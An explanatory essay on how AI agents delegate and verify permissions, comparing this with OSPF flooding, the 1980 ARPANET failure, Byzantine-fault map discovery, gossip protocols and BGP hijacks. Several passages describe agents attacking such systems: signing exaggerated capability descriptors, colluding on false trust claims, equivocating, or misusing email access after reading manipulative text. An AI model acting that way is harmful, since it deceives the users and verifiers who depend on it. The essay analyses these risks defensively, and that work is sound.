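# How AI agents share and agree on permissions and trust information

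## What agents share when they share permissions

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works through a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools its operator has connected (such as a web browser, a mail account or a payment service), observes the outcome and plans again. The report calls a group of agents a multi-agent system when they can affect what the others do or know.

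Agents with different owners have begun to hand work to each other because no single agent has access to everything. A phone assistant, for example, needs the shop's own agent to look up the shop's stock records. Until recently, programmers had to write special code for each pair of agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, gives them a common format for requests and replies, as Rijo explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and Huawei's assistant Celia uses it to pass long-running tasks to agents inside apps. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in promoting it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another.

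Some agents already handle money. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 agents, each acting for one employee with a budget of $100, negotiated over second-hand goods and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without a human approving any of them. But one company ran all the agents and the marketplace, so there was little reason to check whether another agent's budget was real. Agents dealing with strangers would need to check that first.

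### Alice, her agents and the Bank

Alice has an agent, Planner, and allows it to spend $500 from her bank account. Planner leaves the shopping to Buyer, an agent that another company runs, and allows Buyer to spend $200 of the $500. A third company's agent, Finder, offers to help and claims it can compare prices. When Buyer tries to pay for something, the request reaches the Bank agent, which must decide whether to release Alice's money. Later Alice withdraws Planner's permission.

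A permission graph shows who has allowed whom to do what. Its nodes are people, agents and resources, which here are Alice, the four agents and the account. Each arrow is a permission. The arrow from Alice to Planner is labeled "up to $500 from the account", and the arrow from Planner to Buyer is labeled "up to $200". No arrow reaches Finder, because it holds no permission. The Bank agent is the verifier, the party that checks a permission before allowing an action.

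Alice never dealt with Buyer, so when Buyer asks for $150, the Bank agent has to look for an unbroken path of arrows from Alice to Buyer. It finds one with limits of $500 and $200, and the smaller limit, $200, covers the request. Passing on all or part of a permission is called delegation, and narrowing it along the way is called attenuation. If Planner had written $800 on the arrow to Buyer, the smallest limit would have been $500, so Planner still would not have passed on more than it had.

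Buyer's $200 is part of Planner's $500, so the limits on the arrows are not enough to determine how much Buyer may spend. It can spend up to $200 minus what it has already spent, or $500 minus what Planner and Buyer have spent together, whichever is less. If Planner has already spent $400, Buyer can spend at most $100, even though its arrow is labeled $200. The Bank agent therefore needs a running total of spending as well as the graph.

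*Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation among agents in much the same way, and each decision comes from evaluating the current graph. The graph's arrows can also carry conditions, such as an expiry date or a cap on the length of the chain. A cap of two arrows would let Planner appoint Buyer but stop Buyer from appointing anyone else.

Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission, removes the arrow from Alice to Planner. The arrow from Planner to Buyer remains, but no path from Alice leads to it, so the Bank agent should refuse Buyer as well, even if Alice never knew Buyer existed. This is easy inside a single product because one company keeps the whole graph. For example, the personal agent in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lets its user choose whether it may only read mail or also send it, and the user can disconnect a service at any time.

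When permissions span several companies, nobody keeps the whole graph of them. Each party knows only the permissions it granted and those that others have told it about. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports a complaint from Sierra, a customer-service AI company, that personal agents often sign in to websites as if they were the customer. The business then has no standard way to know that it is dealing with an agent, or what the customer approved. Sierra and Meta are developing a protocol to fill this gap. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* says that the customer will decide whether the agent may change an account or only view it, and the business will set its own limits.

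### Three kinds of statement

Alice, the agents and the Bank send each other statements, and different statements must meet different standards to be good.

A permission statement grants or withdraws a right. When Alice declares that Planner may spend $500, her declaration creates the permission, because the account is hers. The Bank agent can check whether the speaker had the authority to make the grant, but the grant itself can't be accurate or inaccurate. If Finder announced that Buyer may spend $1,000 of Alice's money, the announcement would be void. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a close counterpart to Alice's grant, called an "intent mandate". IBM's *AI gets a wallet* gives the example of a shopper who wants concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The shopper signs an intent mandate, which records the instruction together with a price limit, the timing and other conditions.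 Once the agent finds tickets that meet them, it generates a second record, the "cart mandate", on the shopper's behalf.

A trust statement is one party's opinion of how reliable another is. Planner may report that Buyer has always delivered, while the Bank agent's own records show two disputes with Buyer. Both agents can be reporting honestly, and neither has to adopt the other's view.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, write that conventional systems treated permission as a stand-in for trust. Once a program had logged in with the right privileges, engineers expected it to behave predictably. A language-model agent may not. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, depending on what text it has just read. Shi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every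 possible agent, whether that agent will ever try to break a given set of permissions. They construct an agent that takes a forbidden action exactly when some arbitrary program halts. A procedure that worked for every agent could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

The theorem limits prediction, however, and the Bank agent can refuse a request for $250 against a limit of $200 without predicting anything. Checking permissions won't catch a $150 purchase that Alice would never have wanted, so an opinion about Buyer is useful there. Shi and colleagues propose dividing a score for trust in the agent's current state by a score for the riskiness of the action. If the result is above a high threshold, the system allows the action. If it falls in a middle band, the system asks the user, and below that it refuses. But even the highest score would not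 entitle Finder to spend Alice's money, because nobody with authority over the account has given it permission.

Finder's claim that it can compare prices belongs to the third kind, the capability statement. Alice cannot make such a statement true by declaring it, and Finder's operator may publish it in good faith and still be wrong. Under A2A, agents publish these claims in an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that describes an agent's skills and address. Rijo notes that an agent asking for work under A2A sees only what the other agent returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Buyer therefore cannot check the claim by inspecting Finder, but it can test Finder or compare a few of its quotes with the shops' own prices.

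One message may mix all three. For example, "Buyer is dependable, knows the furniture market and may spend $200" contains an opinion, a factual claim and a grant, and the Bank agent has to judge each by its own standard.

### What a signature proves

Agents can protect any of these statements with a digital signature. The signer has two matched numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares freely. It computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and the text of the message. Anyone who has the text, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If someone changes "$200" to "$900" along the way, the check fails. Even if a message passes through strangers, the recipient can tell who issued it and that nobody altered it, provided that the recipient knows whose public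 key it is using and nobody has stolen the private key.

A signature doesn't prove that the signed text is true. This hardly matters for a permission statement, because once the Bank agent knows that Alice signed the grant, it knows that she made it. She may have withdrawn the grant since then, but checking the signature won't reveal this, because the result is the same before and after a revocation. On a trust statement, a signature shows whose opinion it is. On Finder's capability statement, it proves that Finder made the claim, but not that Finder has the capability.

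A chain of delegation needs more than one signature. An essay from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes a case like Alice's, in which a payer asks a bookkeeper agent for a payment and the bookkeeper asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Its author, who is also developing a scheme to solve the problem, argues that neither a signed Agent Card nor an ordinary access token proves that this particular payment follows from that particular instruction. The Bank agent would need Alice's signature on Planner's permission and Planner's signature on Buyer's. One way to supply both is a delegation token, a credential that carries the whole chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several recent proposals converge on the same advice, which is to keep the chain, narrow the permission at every step, tie it to one task and leave evidence for an audit.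 It calls this an intuition that a few early sources share, which seems a fair description of the evidence.

### Spreading statements and agreeing on them

Suppose the bank runs two copies of the Bank agent, East and West, so that customers can pay when one of them is down. Both copies need the arrows of the graph. The simplest way to deliver them is flooding, in which a node that receives a new report passes it to all its neighbours, they pass it to theirs, and so on until every node has it. Nodes ignore reports they have already seen, so the process stops, and each report takes at most two messages per link, one in each direction.

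Once East and West hold the same reports, each can compute locally whether a path leads from Alice to Buyer and what the smallest limit on that path is. If both apply the same rule, they get the same answer and don't need to vote.

Problems arise when the order of events matters. Suppose Alice withdraws Planner's permission at about the same time as Buyer asks for $150. East receives the withdrawal first and refuses, while West receives the purchase request first and pays. Each soon receives the message it was missing, but the two signed statements they now both hold don't show which came first. Timestamps would help only if every sender were honest and had an accurate clock. Flooding also doesn't stop Buyer from asking East and West for $200 each in the same second.

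Agents can do this with a consensus protocol, which lets participants decide on one value or one order of events. Such a protocol should have three properties. Agreement means that no two honest participants decide differently. Validity ties the decision to what the participants put in. In one common version, if all the honest participants propose the same value, they must decide on that value. Termination means that every honest participant eventually decides. Any two of these are easy to achieve without the third. If East and West always refuse, they have agreement and termination but not validity, because they would refuse even a payment that both had found to be in order. If they wait forever, they never disagree or decide wrongly, but they lack termination. Achieving all three is hard. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee them if messages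 may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. Many practical protocols therefore guarantee agreement at all times, but termination only while the network works reasonably well.

Mastercard's service for payments between agents, launched in June 2026, writes the permissions that people grant their agents onto blockchains, which are shared records whose keepers use consensus to settle the order of entries. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, explains that several parties can look up the permissions there, which they could not do in a private database. In an example from Mastercard's announcement (2026) that resembles Alice's, the owner of a new flower shop gives an agent one budget to spend on a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different providers. Weiss notes that agents still make only a small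 fraction of all payments. Consensus requires extra messages and waiting, so it is useful to know which statements need it.

The resources needed to reach agreement also depend on how participants fail. In a crash fault, a participant sends honest messages until it stops for good. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including lying and colluding with others. The name comes from a thought experiment in which Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, must agree by messenger on whether to attack. Protocols generally need more honest participants to withstand Byzantine faults than to withstand only crashes. A fault can be Byzantine without any intent to deceive. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers and misstated confidence among the habits of language models, and an agent that unknowingly sends a made-up report does the same damage as one whose owner told it to lie.

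Equivocation is a form of lying in which one participant tells others different things about the same matter. For example, Planner might send East a signed statement that Buyer may spend $200 and send West a signed statement that Buyer may spend nothing. East and West would each find the signature valid. Signatures don't prevent equivocation, but they make it risky. If both statements claim to be Planner's one current instruction, East and West can prove that Planner lied, but only once they compare the statements.

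### Five questions

Systems that share such statements come from fields as far apart as internet routing and online chat. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. Who speaks, and about what does that party have authority or knowledge? Alice can grant access to her account, but she cannot certify Finder's skill.
2. How does the statement spread? Planner may flood its grant to every verifier, post it in a shared record or hand it to Buyer to carry.
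3. Who checks it, and against what? The Bank agent can check signatures and limits by itself, while a claim about comparing prices calls for a test.
4. What happens when statements conflict? East and West need a rule for the case in which Buyer's purchase and Alice's withdrawal cross on the way.
5. What can a liar achieve?

The last question can often be answered in dollars. A dishonest Bank agent can empty Alice's account. If the Bank agent enforces the limits, a dishonest Buyer can waste up to $200 of her money and a dishonest Planner up to $500. Finder holds no permission, but it can lead an honest Buyer to waste the same $200 by quoting false prices.

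## How link-state routing floods reports and computes locally

Internet engineers had to share a graph among many machines long before AI agents existed. A router, a machine that forwards packets of data, needs a map of the network to send each packet the right way, but it can observe only its own links. In link-state routing, every router floods a report on its own links to all the others, collects their reports and computes its routes from the combined map. The first protocol of this kind ran on the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), a successor, is still widely used. It runs inside an autonomous system, a group of routers that share one routing protocol and usually have one owner (Moy, 1998, *OSPF Version 2*). Another protocol, BGP, handles routing between these groups.

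### Reports and flooding

An OSPF router finds its neighbours by exchanging short Hello messages with them, typically every 10 seconds on a local network. If it hears nothing from a neighbour for about four intervals, it treats the link as down. It then issues a report listing its working links and a metric for each. An administrator sets the metrics, and links with lower metrics attract more traffic.

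The report also carries the identity of the router that issued it, a sequence number that rises by one with each new version, an age in seconds, and a checksum. The checksum is a short number computed from the rest of the report (apart from the age, which changes on the way), and it reveals accidental damage. When a report arrives from a neighbour, the router does the following:

1. It recomputes the checksum and discards the report if the result doesn't match.
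2. It looks up the copy it already holds of the same report and compares the sequence numbers.
3. If the arriving report is newer, the router stores it in place of the old one, acknowledges it and sends it on to its other neighbours.
4. If the two are the same, the router sends the report no further.
5. If the arriving report is older, the router sends its own newer copy back.

A sender repeats a report, typically every five seconds, until the neighbour acknowledges it. A router that has just started compares its collection of reports with a neighbour's and asks for any reports it is missing. If the network stays connected and stops changing for a moment, all routers end up with the same collection, which Moy calls the link-state database.

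If two versions of a report have the same sequence number but different contents, routers keep the one with the larger checksum. The checksum doesn't indicate which version is newer, but every router keeps the same one because they all apply the same rule.

Reports also expire after one hour, so routers stop using reports from a router that has disappeared from the network. To keep a report current, its issuer sends a fresh version at least every 30 minutes. An issuer can withdraw a report early by setting its age to one hour and flooding it again. The protocol forbids routers from doing this to other routers' reports.

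### Four routers and a loop

Suppose four routers, W, X, Y and Z, form a ring. Link W-X has a cost of 1, X-Z has a cost of 2, Z-Y has a cost of 1, and Y-W has a cost of 5, each the same in both directions.

Once W holds all four reports, it runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which builds a tree of the shortest paths from W, meaning those with the lowest total link weight. W keeps a list of candidate routers it has found a path to. At each step, it moves the candidate with the shortest path into the tree, reads that router's report and checks whether the links listed there lead to new routers or offer shorter paths to existing candidates.

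| Router added to the tree | Cost from W | Candidates afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | X at 1, Y at 5 |
| X | 1 | Z at 3, Y at 5 |
| Z | 3 | Y at 4 |
| Y | 4 | none |

W first finds Y over the direct link at a cost of 5, then replaces that path with the one through X and Z, which costs 4. W can always safely add the cheapest candidate, because any other path to it would pass through a candidate that costs at least as much to reach, and no link has a negative cost. W needs only the first hop of each path, which here is X for all three destinations.

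Now the link between X and Z breaks. X detects the break and computes new routes. Its only remaining path to Z runs through W and Y and costs 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, so X sends packets for Z to W. But X's new report hasn't reached W yet. On W's old map, the cheapest path to Z still runs through X, so W sends the packets back. Each packet bounces between the two routers until W updates its routes or the packet reaches its hop limit. Once W has received the report and recomputed, it sends packets for Z through Y, at a cost of 6. W doesn't have to wait for Z's report about the broken link, because Dijkstra's algorithm in OSPF skips any link that only one end reports.

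The four routers agree on a map without voting because each report has only one legitimate author. Only X reports on X's links, so two honest reports about them can differ only because one is older, and the routers keep the one with the higher sequence number. They then run the same algorithm on the same reports and get the same map. Their routes differ because each router starts from itself, but the routes are consistent. If W's shortest path to Z begins with X, the rest of that path is a shortest path from X to Z, so every hop brings the packet closer to Z.

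The routers disagree only while a change is spreading, and OSPF can tolerate this because the damage is small. A computer can resend a packet that got lost in a loop. But if W and X were two copies of the Bank agent with different maps, one might pay out money it could not get back.

### The ARPANET failure of 1980

The method requires every router to determine which report is newer. On 27 October 1980, the ARPANET's switches could not do this, and the network was unusable for several hours. Rosen (1981) reports in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* that almost no switch could communicate reliably with any other. Engineers restarted some switches, which worked well until they rejoined the network and failed like the rest.

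Each switch flooded a report at least once a minute and at most a dozen times a minute. Sequence numbers had six bits, so they ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. The switches therefore treated 2 as later than 62. In general, report n counted as later than report m if n was larger by at most 32 or smaller by more than 32.

When the engineers examined the switches' memory, they found it full of reports from a single switch, number 50, which was no longer even on the network. All these reports carried one of three sequence numbers, 8, 40 or 44:

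- 40 counted as later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32, which is not more than 32.
- 44 counted as later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4.
- 8 counted as later than 44, because 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

The reports kept replacing one another. A switch that held 8 accepted 40 and passed it on, then did the same with 44, then with 8 again. This took so much processing time and memory that the switches stopped answering the messages their neighbours used to test the lines, so the neighbours declared the lines dead.

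Normally the three reports could not have been in the network at the same time, since a switch needed two or three minutes to count from 8 to 40. Rosen's explanation starts with the numbers in binary, where 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Changing one 1 in 44 to a 0 gives 40, and changing another gives 8. The reports were otherwise identical, and a neighbour of switch 50 had a hardware fault that dropped bits. Most likely there was only one real report, number 44, and a faulty switch damaged its number twice. The network's checksums protected packets only on the wire. To resend a report, a switch rebuilt it from unprotected tables in its memory and computed a new checksum, even if the number was damaged.

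The engineers worked out a fix in less than an hour, which was to make every switch ignore reports from switch 50. Distributing it took several more hours because they could reach most switches only through the network that had failed. As a permanent repair, they changed "at most 32" to "less than 32" in the rule. This breaks the circle because neither 8 nor 40 is now later than the other. Rosen did not promise that the change would prevent all related failures, and other circles are still possible. Under the new rule, 21 is still later than 0, 42 is later than 21, and 0 is later than 42.

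OSPF's sequence numbers run in a straight line instead, so the larger number is always newer. 44 is newer than both 40 and 8, and no set of reports can form a circle in which each is newer than the one before. The 32-bit field holds about 4.3 billion numbers, and a router may issue a new version of a report at most once every five seconds, so using them all would take about 680 years. The router would then have to withdraw its last report and wait for its neighbours to acknowledge the withdrawal before starting again from the lowest number. The checksum now stays with the report in memory, and each router checks it again every five minutes.

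Every switch on the ARPANET applied the comparison rule correctly, but to damaged data. That was enough to bring down the network because the rule could order updates in a circle, with no newest one. Agents that flood permission statements would also need to number them in a sequence that doesn't wrap around.

### Routers that lie

Linear sequence numbers let a forger replace a true report with a false one that has a higher number. Suppose X's latest report has number 50, and Y floods a report in X's name with number 51 that leaves out X's link to W. The other routers accept it and stop using the link. But flooding also brings the forgery to X, which receives a report in its own name with a higher number than any it has issued. X then reissues its true report with number 52, which replaces the forgery everywhere. Moy describes this rule as a way for a router that has restarted and forgotten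 its old sequence numbers to overtake its own earlier reports, and it works against forgeries for the same reason.

Y can still do harm by forging repeatedly. X can issue a new version at most once every five seconds, but other routers accept one every second, so Y could keep a false version in circulation much of the time. OSPF can authenticate packets, but the passwords or keys belong to a particular network link, so they show only that a packet came from a router allowed on that link, not that X wrote the report inside it. If X signed its reports with a private key, Y could not forge them.

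Signatures wouldn't stop Y from making false reports about itself. Both ends must report a link, so Y can't invent one to X on its own. But only Y reports the cost of sending from Y to W, so it can attract traffic by reporting a cost of 1 instead of 5. It can also report that it has a small network attached that no other router serves. No second router can confirm or deny this, so the others will send Y that network's traffic.

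In *Discovering Network Topology in the Presence of Byzantine Faults*, Nesterenko and Tixeuil asked how much nodes can learn about their network's map when up to k of them are Byzantine and none can use cryptography. In their model, a node can tell which neighbour delivered a message, but not whether that neighbour changed it. They proved that this depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network. The ring of four routers has connectivity 2, because it stays connected if any one router is lost, but removing X and Y would separate W from Z.

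The network's connectivity must be greater than k, the number of lying nodes, to guarantee that the honest nodes either learn the map or detect that some node is lying. It must be greater than 2k to guarantee that they learn the map despite the lies. Both results depend on disjoint paths, which connect the same two nodes but share no nodes in between. A network with connectivity c has at least c such paths between any two nodes. With k + 1 paths, at least one has no liars, so at least one true copy of each honest report arrives and contradicts any altered copy. With 2k + 1 paths, at least k + 1 unaltered copies arrive. A node can then accept a report once it receives k + 1 matching copies over disjoint paths, because at least one of those paths has no liars.

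Routers in the ring can therefore detect a single liar, but they can't learn the ring's true map when one is present. If X tells W that Z has two links and Y tells W that Z has only one, W knows that something is wrong but can't tell which report is true. Four routers would need all six possible links between them to reach a connectivity of 3. If the connectivity is too low even for detection, the liars may be the only connection between two parts of the network, and they can give each part a false map of the other.

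Nesterenko and Tixeuil also give an algorithm for each task that works whenever the connectivity is high enough. The detecting algorithm also catches invented nodes, because every path to one passes through a liar, which leaves too few disjoint paths. The learning algorithm needs more traffic, because each message must list the nodes it has visited so that recipients can check whether two paths were disjoint. By the paper's formulas, a network of 100 nodes with 10 links each would transmit at most about 1.1 million node names to detect lies, and up to about 22 million to learn the map. If its connectivity were 10, it could detect lies with as many as nine liars present, but could learn the map with no more than four.

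Signatures would make learning much easier. A liar on the path could withhold an honest node's report but not alter it. One honest path would therefore be enough to deliver the report, so a connectivity of k + 1 would be sufficient. This assumes that every node already knows the others' public keys.

Honest nodes cannot tell whether two lying (Byzantine) nodes share a link, even with more paths or signatures. Nesterenko and Tixeuil prove this by comparing two networks that are identical except that two Byzantine nodes are linked in only one of them. If those two nodes send the same messages in both networks, every other node receives the same information and must draw the same map, which is wrong in one of them. In the proof the Byzantine nodes hide a real link, but they can invent one just as easily. Each reports a link to the other, and honest nodes pass both reports on unchanged along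 every path, so all copies match even though the link is false. The two reports also pass OSPF's check that both ends agree, and the Byzantine nodes can sign them.

### What Alice's agents would flood

To use this method for permissions, each party would flood a report listing the arrows that start from it. Alice's report would list Planner with a limit of $500, and Planner's would list Buyer with a limit of $200. Finder has nothing to grant, but it could flood its claim that it can compare prices. Each report would carry a signature, a sequence number and an expiry time. To revoke Planner's permission, Alice would issue a new version of her report without the arrow to Planner.

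The Bank agent could then find Buyer's limit with a small change to Dijkstra's algorithm. OSPF looks for the path with the lowest total cost, while the Bank agent would look for the path whose smallest limit is highest. The algorithm still works because adding an arrow to a path can never raise the path's smallest limit, just as adding a link can never lower its total cost.

Collusion matters less for permission grants than for router links. If Planner and Buyer collude to announce an arrow from Planner to Buyer, the arrow is real, because Planner may grant it, and Alice's limit still applies. Trust and capability statements lack this protection. Planner and Finder could both sign a false statement that Finder has completed a hundred jobs for Planner, and no third party could refute it by comparing reports.

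The analogy also fails on privacy. Every router in an OSPF area has a full map of the area, which rarely matters because the routers usually have the same owner. If Alice flooded her report, Finder and every other company's agent would learn how much she lets Planner spend, though only the Bank agent among them needs to know.

Size is another obstacle. If a million agents each renewed one report every 30 minutes, as OSPF routers do, every agent would have to process about 550 reports a second, nearly all of them about agents it has never dealt with. OSPF reduces its load by dividing large networks into areas. Routers at the border of an area pass on summaries instead of the full map. A company could likewise announce that its purchasing department may spend $10,000 without listing each agent's limit, but outsiders would then have to trust the summary.

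Companies are unlikely to compute their answers in the same way. Suppose Alice also gives Buyer $50 directly. One bank might add this to the $200 that Buyer has from Planner and allow $250, while another might use only the larger grant and allow $200. Given identical reports, the first bank would approve a $220 purchase and the second would refuse it. The same problem arises in OSPF. Moy's version changed a rule for choosing between certain outside routes, and he recommends that all routers in a network use the same setting because a mixture can cause loops. Similarly, two copies of the Bank agent that guard the same account need to use the same rule, though banks that guard different accounts can safely use different ones.

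Even with identical rules, sequence numbers order only the statements of one author, so they cannot settle whether Alice's withdrawal came before Buyer's purchase.

### Gossip and expiring descriptors

Some researchers want AI agents to spread information by gossip. This is similar to flooding, but an agent exchanges news with a few randomly chosen peers at regular intervals instead of sending each new report to all its neighbours. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) proposes adding gossip to A2A, which assumes that an agent already knows whom to contact. Agents could then learn of newcomers, failures and one another's skills without a central directory. The paper offers a research agenda, not a complete design.

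Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, develop the idea into a layer that would run beneath A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. They model the spread of news like an epidemic:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of agents that have the news, N is the total number of agents, and β is the rate at which agents pass the news on. While few agents have the news, the bracket is close to 1 and I grows almost exponentially. Growth slows as more contacts reach agents that already have it. If the number doubled every round, reaching a thousand agents would take about 10 rounds and reaching a million about 20. In practice the last few agents take longer, and the sender never learns for certain that everyone has the news. Habiba and Khan therefore advise against relying on gossip alone where events need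 a strict order or all agents need the same view at once. They also advise against it for confidential data. Alice's revocation must be certain to arrive and her spending limits must stay private, so gossip suits Finder's advertisement better than either.

Khan and colleagues also argue that gossip makes agents' views of the world converge. They define D as the sum of the differences between every pair of agents. In their model, D shrinks by a fixed share η each round, so that D(t+1) ≈ (1 − η)D(t). D would then approach zero, but they assume that each exchange brings the agents closer together, which is the point in doubt. Their design would merge conflicting information partly by its meaning, using models that convert similar texts into similar numbers. Two agents with different models could merge the same reports differently, and then the reason OSPF's routers agree would no longer apply.

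Gossip spreads false claims as quickly as true ones. Both papers suggest two remedies, which are to use signatures or to have agents act on news only after hearing it from several independent peers. The second is hard to apply because five peers may all be repeating the same liar's claim. Nesterenko and Tixeuil's algorithm for learning the map avoids this by recording each message's path, but even disjoint paths prove little if one company runs an agent on each. And if none of the five peers has tried Finder's service, their agreement is no evidence that Finder can compare prices.

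*Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) designs signed capability descriptors that expire, and tests them in a simulator. Each descriptor lists the agent's identity, address, service and policies, as well as when the descriptor was created and how long it is valid. Agents send their descriptors to a shared registry instead of flooding them. Because anyone can read the descriptors, they may reveal which tools an agent has installed, so the paper recommends publishing only broad categories and giving details later over a secure connection.

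The simulation had 20 to 200 agents, of which about 70% could generate images and 30% could publish them. Each job required one agent to make a poster and another to publish it. In one test, up to half of the agents signed exaggerated descriptors to rise in the rankings. This was a form of Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to gain influence. When the requesting agent took the top-ranked candidate, the success rate fell sharply as the share of dishonest agents grew. It fell much less when the requester first gave several image generators a small test task and moved on to the next candidate if one failed.

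A second test concerned honest agents whose abilities changed, for example because a battery ran low. A job given to an agent with an outdated descriptor failed 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues tried descriptor lifetimes from 5 to 60 seconds. Longer lifetimes left more outdated descriptors in the registry, while shorter ones required more renewal messages. The best compromise was about 15 seconds, with a renewal roughly every 12. That figure depends on how fast the simulated abilities changed, and the simulator represented the match between requests and skills as a single score, so the result doesn't show what lifetime would suit real agents. It does suggest why the design uses a registry, since if a million agents flooded descriptors at that rate, each would receive more than 80,000 a second.

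Expiry removes outdated descriptors, but a dishonest agent can keep a false one from expiring by renewing it every 12 seconds, the same interval other agents use.

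## How BGP handles networks that lie

The internet's autonomous systems have many owners, some of them competitors, so they don't share one map as OSPF's routers do. They exchange routes with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each autonomous system, or network for short, has a number and exchanges messages only with its direct neighbours. It announces that it can deliver traffic to a block of addresses and lists the path of networks the traffic will cross. A neighbour that receives several paths to the same block picks one, adds its own number to the front and chooses which neighbours to send it to. It rejects any path that already contains its own number, which prevents loops.

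Money drives most of these choices. *Securing BGP ASAP* (Furuness, Morris and colleagues) describes the usual model. A network prefers paths through its customers, who pay it, then paths through peers, with which it exchanges traffic for free, and last paths through providers, which it pays. It compares lengths only between paths of the same kind. It tells all its neighbours about its customers' routes but tells only its customers about routes from peers and providers, because it would earn nothing by carrying traffic from one provider to another. Real networks sometimes depart from this model.

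Suppose the bank in Alice's case runs its own network, Bank, and buys its connection from a provider, Citynet. Citynet buys its connection from Northnet, a large network that peers with another large network, Southnet. Hostco, a small hosting company, buys from both Northnet and Southnet.

Northnet learns the path Citynet–Bank from Citynet and announces Northnet–Citynet–Bank to Southnet and Hostco. Southnet adds itself and announces the resulting four-network path to Hostco. Hostco picks the shorter path, the one it received from Northnet, and doesn't tell either provider which it chose. None of the five networks knows all the connections. Hostco, for example, knows two paths to the bank, but it can't tell whether the bank has a second provider or what other paths Southnet turned down.

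Unlike OSPF's routers, networks with private preferences may never settle on their routes. Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008), in *Interdomain Routing and Games*, use a standard example in which A, B and C each have a direct link to D. A would rather go through B, B through C, and C through A, provided in each case that the neighbour uses its own direct link. If A switches to B, C can't have its favourite path, because A no longer goes direct. B then switches to C, which takes away A's favourite path, so A returns to its direct link. C then switches to A, B returns to its direct link, A switches to B again, and the cycle repeats forever.

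Researchers call such a circle of preferences a dispute wheel. Without one, BGP settles on a single stable set of routes. The business model above rules out dispute wheels as long as no network is indirectly its own customer, so the internet's stability depends a good deal on common commercial practice.

### A false origin, a short path and a leak

Hostco can draw in traffic meant for the bank by announcing any of three paths:

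| Hostco announces | Northnet sends the bank's traffic to | Southnet sends it to |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | Citynet | Northnet |
| Hostco | Hostco | Hostco |
| Hostco–Bank | Citynet or Hostco (a tie) | Hostco |
| Hostco–Northnet–Citynet–Bank, to Southnet only | Citynet | Hostco |

The path "Hostco" is a false origin, a claim that the bank's addresses belong to Hostco. Northnet and Southnet both choose the false path, Northnet because it is the shorter of two customer paths and Southnet because it prefers any customer to a peer. Citynet still delivers correctly because the bank is its direct customer. But Hostco could also catch Citynet's traffic by announcing only part of the bank's block. Routers use the most specific block that contains an address, and Citynet has no other route for the smaller block. Pakistan Telecom redirected YouTube's traffic this way in 2008, when it tried to block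 the site inside Pakistan and its provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reports that the disruption lasted roughly two hours.

With Hostco–Bank, Hostco names the right owner but invents a link to it. Engineers call this a forged-origin hijack.

The longest path is true, since Hostco does reach the bank through Northnet and Citynet, but Hostco was not supposed to offer that path to Southnet. This is a route leak, and it sends a large network's traffic through a small hosting company. Many leaks are accidents. On 22 January 2026, a configuration error at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, caused a router in Miami to leak routes for 25 minutes. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) explains that other companies' traffic poured into the Miami site, where links became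 congested and filters discarded some of it. A leak by the Venezuelan provider CANTV on 2 January attracted more suspicion because US forces captured Nicolás Maduro at about that time. But Herdes, in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, counted eleven leak events by CANTV since early December and thinks careless export rules are the more likely cause.

### Signed records of who owns which addresses

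The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of an address block sign a record, called a Route Origin Authorization, that names the network allowed to originate the block. The record can also permit announcements of smaller blocks within that block, down to a stated size. Other networks use route origin validation to compare each announcement with these records, and they drop announcements that conflict with them.

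If the bank signs such a record for its network, Northnet and Southnet can drop Hostco's false origin. They can't use it to drop the path Hostco–Bank, which ends with the right number, or the leak.

The check has become common. IPinfo found that signed records covered 70% of routes in autumn 2026, up from 54% a year earlier. A typical route that failed the check was visible from two of IPinfo's monitoring points, compared with about 596 for a valid one. IPinfo's *RPKI by Country* (2026) reports that 65.0% of addresses were valid on 28 September 2026 and another 34.9% had no record. Much of the year's growth came from China, where the valid share rose from 3.7% to 83.0%.

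Attackers can get around origin validation by forging the origin. Furuness and colleagues simulated attacks on a map of the real internet and found that a forged-origin hijack attracted traffic from about 30% of networks, regardless of how many networks validated origins.

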